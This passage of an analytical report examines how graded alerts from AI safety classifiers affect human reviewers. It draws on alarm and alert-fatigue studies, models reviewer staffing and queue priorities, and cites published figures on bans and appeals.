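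They therefore favour low thresholds, but warn against applying this result to systems whose alerts are mostly false. About 70% of the binary alerts in their second experiment were true. Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with the same kind of display, reports that higher false alarm rates worsened performance on the other tasks and that graded alerts did not offset the decline.

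### Rare faults and the chance to check

Graded alerts may help more when problems are rare. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, had 40 students fly simulated 20-minute missions while an alarm system monitored the engines. Graded alerts improved the accuracy of the students' decisions more when the probability of an engine problem was 10% than when it was 90%, probably because operators can answer every alert when nearly all are true, and don't need help sorting them.

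*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared binary and three-level alarms for two kinds of fault, with 60 students. Half of the binary alarms were true. In the three-level system, 90% of alarms and 10% of warnings were true. The students first decided whether to acknowledge an alert. If they acknowledged it, they saw the plant's indicators and decided whether there was a fault.

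The researchers scored both decisions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the simpler fault, the results were:

| Decision | Binary | Three-level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to acknowledge the alert | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Whether there is a fault | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The study's design nearly guarantees the large difference in the first row, because nobody can do better than chance when every alarm looks the same and half are true. Once the students could see the indicators, the binary group did nearly as well on one fault. A larger gap remained for the other fault, whose indicators were sometimes misleading, with scores of 0.66 and 0.76.

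Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe giving operators information to check alarms as another way to counter the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiment included such a condition, in which participants could open a picture of the container and count the marks on it. Sixteen marks meant a fault, and fifteen meant that the container was sound.

Participants with the binary system checked 92% of its alarms. Those with the three-level system also checked 92% of warnings, but only 37% of alarms. They repaired the remaining containers without checking them. Errors fell sharply in both groups, and the two systems no longer differed in accuracy, though the three-level group still completed more orders. When checking is easy and conclusive, graded alerts may save effort without improving decisions.

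### Drug alerts in hospitals

Many hospital prescribing systems warn doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, and doctors override most of these alerts. Some hospitals divide the alerts into tiers, but the tiers normally show severity, while the levels of a three-level alarm show likelihood. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how many levels of severity there should be.

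In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues analysed past inpatient alerts from two hospitals that checked prescriptions for drug interactions, to see whether tiers affected compliance. One hospital tiered its alerts by severity and the other did not. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, according to a summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

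This effect is much larger than in most laboratory studies, but the tiers may not have caused all of it. The two hospitals could have differed in their staff, patients and software, and nobody randomly assigned clinicians to one system or the other. The rate of exactly 100% may also mean that clinicians couldn't override those alerts. If the software blocked the prescription, the rate reflects the software's rules and is little evidence of how people respond to a tier.

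Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. A severity label alone may have little effect if clinicians can override every alert in the same way.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. This made the system closer to a binary alarm with a stricter threshold. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The researchers looked separately at orders that raised only one alert, so that they could tell which alert the clinician was responding to.

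| Orders with a single interaction alert | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled but remained very low. Clinicians' behaviour may not have changed. The earlier data don't distinguish severe alerts from intermediate ones, and if clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced exactly this increase.

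The hospital had also hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to other alerts, but the acceptance rate for duplicate prescription alerts stayed at 7.7%, and the rate for drug allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

People who override most warnings may be right to do so. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, so most seem to have been reasonable. One combination of blood thinners caused about half of all the alerts, so fixing that one rule might have helped more than any new set of alert levels.

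### How AI traffic differs

The biggest difference between these experiments and the review of AI traffic is the base rate. The table includes the flight simulation by Bustamante and Bliss and the invented million-request service.

| Setting | Base rate | Predictive value of a warning | Predictive value of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic display | more than 50% | about 50% | 71% to 81% |
| Nuclear plant | 50% | 10% | 90% |
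| Chemical plant | 30% | 29% | 88% |
| Flight simulation | 1% | 5% | 88% |
| Million-request service | 0.01% | 0.6% | 38% |

Researchers use high base rates because they need enough real events in a short session. In the chemical plant experiment, a student saw a true warning about once a minute. A reviewer for the million-request service would read about 160 warnings for each true one. None of these experiments shows whether people keep reading carefully when so few of the warnings are true.

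Reviewers who used probability matching, opening alerts only as often as alerts are true, would miss most of the harmful requests the classifier caught. They would still find many more with three levels than with a binary alarm. With a binary alarm at the lower threshold, 1.8% of alerts are true, so reviewers would open 92 of the 5,092 alerts and find about two harmful requests. With three levels, they would open 61 of the 161 alarms and find about 23, and open 31 of the 4,931 warnings and probably find none. Even among alarms, only 38% are true, which is in the range where many of Manzey and colleagues' participants began to ignore nearly all alerts.

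Reviewers of AI traffic may behave quite differently, though, because they can read the request before deciding. In that respect, they are like the participants who could check containers, and who did so for 92% of warnings. But those participants could find the answer within seconds by counting marks in a picture, while reviewers may still find a request about malware ambiguous after reading it carefully.

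Operators also risk errors at the upper level if they act without checking. When a container raised an alarm, participants who could check it repaired it without checking 63% of the time. This was usually right because 88% of the alarms were true. A reviewer who blocked users without checking when only 38% of alarms were true would be wrong more often than right.

Most of these laboratory participants were students who worked for less than an hour and had a second task to do at the same time. They also received feedback on their mistakes or were told how reliable the alerts were. A professional reviewer may have no second task and far more experience, but may never learn which decisions were wrong.

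## How graded alerts change review workload

When people review a filter's alerts, the number of alerts determines how many reviewers the operator needs. If the operator can't employ that many, some alerts go unread, and the operator can use the alert levels to help decide which ones.

### From alerts to reviewers

The calculation is simple:

reviewers = alerts per day × minutes per review / working minutes per day

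If a review takes five minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day reading alerts, one reviewer handles 360 / 5 = 72 alerts a day. The table applies this rate to the million-request example, assuming that reviewers recognise every harmful request they read.

| Level | Alerts a day | Reviewers needed | Harmful requests found | Review time per harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 161 | 2.2 | 61 | 13 minutes |
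| Warnings | 4,931 | 68.5 | 31 | 13 hours |

Reading the alarms takes slightly more than two reviewers, while the warnings take about 68 and contain half as many harmful requests. Two reviewers would fall behind by 17 alarms a day, so the operator needs either a third reviewer or a few hours of help from the people reading warnings.

Five minutes per alert is an assumption, and the number of reviewers needed is proportional to it. If 20 seconds were enough, five people could read all 5,092 alerts. Confirmed cases may take far longer. If each of the 61 true alarms led to an hour of further investigation, that work would occupy another ten people. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, investigations after a successful attack lasted 53 days on average, and most attacks needed more than one analyst. A break-in is much more complicated than a harmful request to a chatbot,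 but an operator should still budget separately for reading alerts and for following them up.

### Three queues for 20 reviewers

Twenty reviewers can read 1,440 alerts a day, or 28% of the total. How many harmful requests they find depends on which alerts they read.

1. **Binary alerts in random order.** The reviewers read 28% of the alerts and find 28% of the 92 harmful requests among them, or about 26.
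2. **Alarms first.** All 161 alarms take up 161 reviews and yield 61 harmful requests. The other 1,279 reviews cover 26% of the warnings and yield about 8 more, for a total of 69.
3. **All alerts ranked by score.** The reviewers start at the top and run out of time at a score of about 3.0. In the bell-curve model, 0.135% of harmless requests score higher than that, or 1,350. So do 84% of the harmful ones, because 3.0 is one standard deviation below their mean. The reviewers find about 84.

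The same steps give the results for other numbers of staff:

| Reviewers | Random order | Alarms first | Ranked by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 55 | 59 |
| 5 | 7 | 62 | 71 |
| 10 | 13 | 65 | 78 |
| 20 | 26 | 69 | 84 |
| 40 | 52 | 78 | 89 |
| 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Two levels of alert provide most of the benefit of a full ranking, especially when there are few staff. Two people who read alarms first find more harmful requests than 40 people who read binary alerts at random. When there are enough staff to read everything, the order affects only how soon they find the harmful requests.

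Extra reviewers add little once the team can review every alarm. A 21st reviewer, reading warnings at random, would find one more harmful request about every two days.

### An upper threshold that fills the day

Reading alarms first finds fewer harmful requests than ranking because reviewers pick warnings at random, so a warning just below the upper threshold is no more likely to be read than one just above the lower threshold. The operator can find as many as ranking does by lowering the upper threshold from 3.72 to about 3.0. This produces about 1,434 alarms a day, almost exactly as many as 20 people can read, and they include the same 84 harmful requests that ranking finds.

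Ndichu and colleagues similarly recommend that systems for ranking security alerts be evaluated only on their top *k* alerts, where *k* is the number analysts can handle in a day. Performance further down the list makes no difference if nobody reviews those alerts.

A threshold that exactly fills reviewers' capacity leaves them unable to handle days with more alarms. If the scores of harmless requests rise by 0.3 standard deviations, the number of alarms at a threshold of 3.0 increases to about 3,550. The 20 reviewers can read only 41% of them, and if they choose which alarms to read at random, they find 34 harmful requests.

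| Queue | Found on a normal day | Found when harmless scores rise by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26 | 12 |
| Alarms first, upper threshold 3.72 | 69 | 64 |
| Alarms first, upper threshold 3.0 | 84 | 34 |
| Ranked by score | 84 | 76 |

The stricter threshold performs worse on a normal day but much better when alarms surge. Operators should therefore leave some review capacity spare, or have reviewers sort the alarms by score whenever there are too many to review.

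With the threshold lowered to 3.0, only 6% of alarms are true, compared with 38% before, so the operator can't reasonably restrict an account because of an alarm alone. One solution is a four-level system that uses 3.0, 3.72 and the original lower threshold. Reviewers then read the alarms above 3.72 first and the warnings between 3.0 and 3.72 next, and the top level keeps its predictive value.

Alarm levels are useful even if ranking requests by score finds at least as many harmful ones. Each level has a fixed threshold, so the operator can attach a rule to it, such as holding the answer or alerting someone on call, and apply the rule as soon as a request arrives. A position in a ranked list shows only that a request scored higher than others that day, and on a quiet day the tenth-highest request may be harmless. With alarms, the operator can also promise to review every one within an hour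 and check whether reviewers did. With a ranked list, reviewers stop at a higher score when traffic is heavy, and nobody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

In practice, operators can combine the two by using levels for rules and deadlines and sorting by score within each level.

### Alarms first, and the warnings that wait

Graded alerts form a priority queue, in which reviewers take a warning only when no alarm is waiting. A reviewer who is halfway through a warning when an alarm arrives normally finishes the warning first.

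Alarms then wait very little, however many warnings are in the queue. Their wait can depend more on the shift pattern than on the number of staff. If the 20 reviewers spread their six-hour shifts evenly over the day, five are on duty at any time and one becomes free about every minute. If they all worked the same six hours, an alarm that arrived just after they left would wait 18 hours.

The entire shortage of review time falls on the warnings. Reviewers have time for 1,279 a day, but 4,931 arrive, so the backlog grows by about 3,650 a day. If reviewers read the oldest warnings first, they fall further behind every day, and after a month they are reading warnings that are 22 days old. If they read the newest first, the reviews stay current, but a warning that isn't read soon will probably never be read.

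Delay is more harmful in systems where the model answers before anyone reads the warning. A review can then stop only the user's next request, so a review three weeks later is nearly useless against someone who needed one day.

During an attack, reviewers read a smaller share of the warnings. If harmful requests in the example rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, alarms rise to about 711. That leaves 729 reviews for about 5,200 warnings, so the share of warnings that reviewers read falls from 26% to 14%, even though 6% of warnings are now true, ten times the usual share. An attacker could also send obvious attacks to keep reviewers away from subtler ones. Reserving some reviews for warnings each day would limit this but would slow responses to alarms.

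### What to do with unread warnings

With 20 reviewers, some warnings will go unread, so the operator has to choose how to handle them. The simplest choice is **expiry**, in which the system deletes or archives any warning that nobody has read within, say, a day. This keeps the queue short, but about 23 of the 31 harmful warnings expire each day. More warnings expire when traffic is heavy, so somebody who knew the busy hours could time harmful activity to match.

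**Sampling** removes that pattern. The system picks 1,279 warnings at random and drops the others, so every warning has a 26% chance of review. Reviewers still miss 23 harmful warnings a day on average, but the operator gets an unbiased estimate of how many warnings are true. Sampling also works better against persistent attackers than against occasional ones. A user who needs only one answer will usually escape review, but if a user's requests raise five separate warnings, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one is 78%, and with ten warnings it is 95%.

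With **batching by account**, a reviewer reads all of a user's warnings together. Suppose each flagged account has three warnings on average, and reading all three takes eight minutes instead of fifteen. In the same staff time, reviewers can then read about 2,400 warnings instead of 1,279, and find about 15 harmful ones instead of 8. They can also notice patterns that aren't visible in any single request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describe action against accounts. OpenAI's reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time.

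Data from the supercomputing centre suggest that grouping related alerts could reduce review work. If 0.01% of its 115 million alerts came from successful attacks, the 11 successful attacks in the period produced about 11,500 alerts, or roughly 1,000 each. Ndichu and colleagues describe a tool called DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of security events so that analysts can label a whole group at once. Its developers reported a 90% reduction in workload. Grouping fails when an attacker spreads requests over many accounts, and a reviewer who skims a long batch may overlook the one harmful request in it.

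The last option is **automatic handling**. A program can clear some warnings, as a second-stage classifier does, or restrict all the unread ones. To bring the warnings within capacity, the program would have to clear 74% of them. Ndichu and colleagues report that alert filters in production are typically allowed to suppress at most 2% of real attacks. A filter that met that limit here would lose less than one harmful warning a day, compared with 23 under expiry.

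The filter would probably do worse than that on warnings, which are hard cases. An attacker may also learn to write requests that the filter clears, and Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of filters in production rarely report defences against this. Reviewers should therefore continue to read a sample of what the filter clears.

Sending every request with an unread warning to a weaker model avoids clearing harmful requests by mistake. The operator also spends less on staff, but about 3,630 harmless requests a day would get a weaker answer.

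A team that receives far more alerts than it can review has to handle some of them automatically. The supercomputing centre has nine security staff and receives 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day. At 72 reviews per person a day, reading them all would take between 330 and 1,860 people. Since 2020, the centre has handled a subset of alerts automatically, for example by blocking the network addresses concerned. Four of the 11 successful attacks could not have been detected from network alerts, even if staff had read them all.

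### How researchers define alert fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues say that alert fatigue emerges when at least one of three measures exceeds a limit that each security centre sets for itself:

- the uninvestigated rate, or the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision;
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge to be malicious;
- the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift.

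This usage is broader than the usual meaning of the term, because the uninvestigated rate can be high simply for lack of staff. In the million-request example, the rate is 72% with 20 reviewers, even if none of them gets tired.

The uninvestigated rate also does not show which alerts go unread. It is 72% for all three queues in the comparison, but reviewers find 26, 69 or 84 harmful requests depending on the queue. In a graded system, the operator should measure the rate separately for each level. When reviewers read alarms first, the rate is 0% for alarms and 74% for warnings.

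Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' own impressions and practitioners' accounts, not measurements, as evidence that accuracy declines during a shift. They also report that analysts cope with too many alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Grading alerts could encourage such skimming if reviewers came to ignore alerts labeled "warning".

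### The Cry Wolf experiment

Few experiments have measured how false alerts affect people who review security alerts. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) describe a web application they built to measure this. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gives the results for 51 participants, recruited through a university's security courses, its IT security office and computing-related mailing lists.

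Each participant judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time, such as Seattle and then Moscow less than two hours later. This could mean that an attacker has the password, but a phone or a private network connection can innocently cause the same pattern. Participants had a written guide and decided whether to pass each alert to a senior analyst. Nobody told them how reliable the alerts were or whether their decisions were right.

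The researchers compared "false alarm rates" of 50% and 86%, by which they meant the share of alerts that were false. Of 50 alerts, 25 were true in one group and 7 in the other.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts that participants escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
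| Time per alert (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

Most of the decline in the second row comes from the larger share of false alerts that the second group received. The medians for the first group imply that participants escalated about 21% of false alerts. If the second group had escalated true and false alerts at the same rates as the first, they would have escalated about 6 true alerts and 9 false ones, and only 39% of their escalations would have been true. The measured 33% isn't much lower, and both groups made about the same share of correct decisions.

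A higher share of false alerts may slow people down, perhaps because they check more carefully when few alerts seem convincing. But false alerts may also take longer to judge than true ones. If participants spent about 8 seconds on a true alert and 24 on a false one, the different proportions of true and false alerts would fully explain both averages. The researchers had not yet compared the times for true and false alerts.

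The two groups did not differ significantly in how much mental effort or frustration they reported. The session took less than an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day. Its conditions were also much less extreme than those in a warning queue like the one in the example, where 99.4% of alerts are false. The paper cites an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when about 99% of the emails were harmless.

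The staffing calculation also leaves out the work of reviewing escalated cases. If reviewers in the million-request example made mistakes at the same rate as the first group, the 20 people reading alarms first would escalate about 57 harmful requests and nearly 290 harmless ones every day. Someone more senior would have to read these roughly 350 cases.

### Too many alerts, or too many false ones

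Reducing false alerts usually lowers the total number of alerts and raises the share that are true. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues separated these two effects in a laboratory experiment with 45 participants (*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*).

Participants watched text messages like those in an industrial control room scroll down a screen. They had to click a button to show whether each message was one of four target alarms, and they compared pairs of rotated shapes when they had time. The researchers varied the interval between messages (1, 4 or 8 seconds) and the share that were targets (2%, 6% or 10%), and assigned five people to each of the nine combinations.

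Participants detected targets less well at one message a second than at the slower rates, and detection did not differ across the slower rates. The share of targets made no significant difference. Stanton and colleagues concluded that designers should concentrate on defining and presenting alarms well instead of suppressing alarms that have already gone off.

With only five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the share of targets. The task was also easier than reviewing requests, because participants only had to match a message to a label. An AI reviewer who spends five minutes on a request works far more slowly than any of these participants, so the experiment's rates don't apply to that work. Still, the result is a reason to give reviewers enough time for each alert, even if the alerts don't improve.

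Stanton and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Sanquist and Fujita that combined grading with suppression. An advanced control-room display used red for anomalies that needed a response, yellow for conditions to watch and green for normal status, and its logic removed 80% of the alarms. With this display, operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control than with an ordinary one. The removed alarms may have carried useful information. The study changed the colours and the number of alarms together, so it can't show which caused the difference.

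### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals provide some of the best counts of false alarms in daily use. In *Intensive care unit alarms*, Siebig, Kuhls and Imhoff (2010) found that only 15% of patient-monitor alarms in one intensive care unit were clinically relevant. A physician watched 982 hours of video and judged 5,934 alarms, about six an hour. About 40% described the patient's condition incorrectly, often because somebody was handling the patient or the equipment. The remaining 45% were technically correct but not clinically relevant.

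Other counts vary with the unit and the definition. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an earlier study in which only 5.5% of 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment, and an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of earlier research, intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

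These figures show how much work false alarms can create, but a low share of relevant alarms does not by itself show that nurses were fatigued. Siebig and colleagues judged whether the alarms were relevant and did not measure whether nurses responded more slowly after many false ones. Nurses can also check an alarm by glancing at the patient, while someone reviewing an AI request has only the text and the account's history.

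### Published figures on human review

AI companies publish little about how people review flagged requests. According to OpenAI's safety page, when its systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it and may dismiss it, give it lower priority or escalate it for more detailed review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may review" flagged content, so it is unclear whether they read every flag. Neither page gives the number of reviews or how long they take.

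Anthropic publishes numbers for account bans and appeals, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and earlier in *Platform Security* (2025).

| | July to December 2024 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4% | 11% |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. If each person can do 72 reviews a day, checking every ban by hand would take about 875 people, and handling the 2,200 daily appeals would take about 30. Anthropic does not say how many bans or appeals were reviewed by a person. Some bans are also unrelated to safety classifiers, such as those for using its products from unsupported countries.

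Only 3.5% of banned users appealed, and 11% of those appeals succeeded, so about 0.4% of all bans were overturned. The 11% may overstate the share of all bans that were wrong, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are presumably more likely to appeal. The 0.4% leaves out users who were wrongly banned and never appealed.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that social media platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems. A rate that high shows that appeals find many mistakes, though it has the same selection problem as Anthropic's figures.

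Mobile Marketing Reads' trade report *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* states that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of them before any person had looked, and TikTok says 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate. If that share applies to all the automatic removals, about 2.5 million were mistakes. The other 6.2% of removals amounts to about 38,000 items a day, which would take more than 500 full-time reviewers at five minutes each. The real number of reviewers could be very different, because moderators may need only seconds for some items.

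None of these figures separates warnings from alarms or shows how long each review took. No AI filter operator is known to publish its review workload by alert level. An operator planning a three-level alarm therefore has to measure its own review times, preferably at each level, because an obvious attack may take seconds to confirm and a borderline question about malware much longer.
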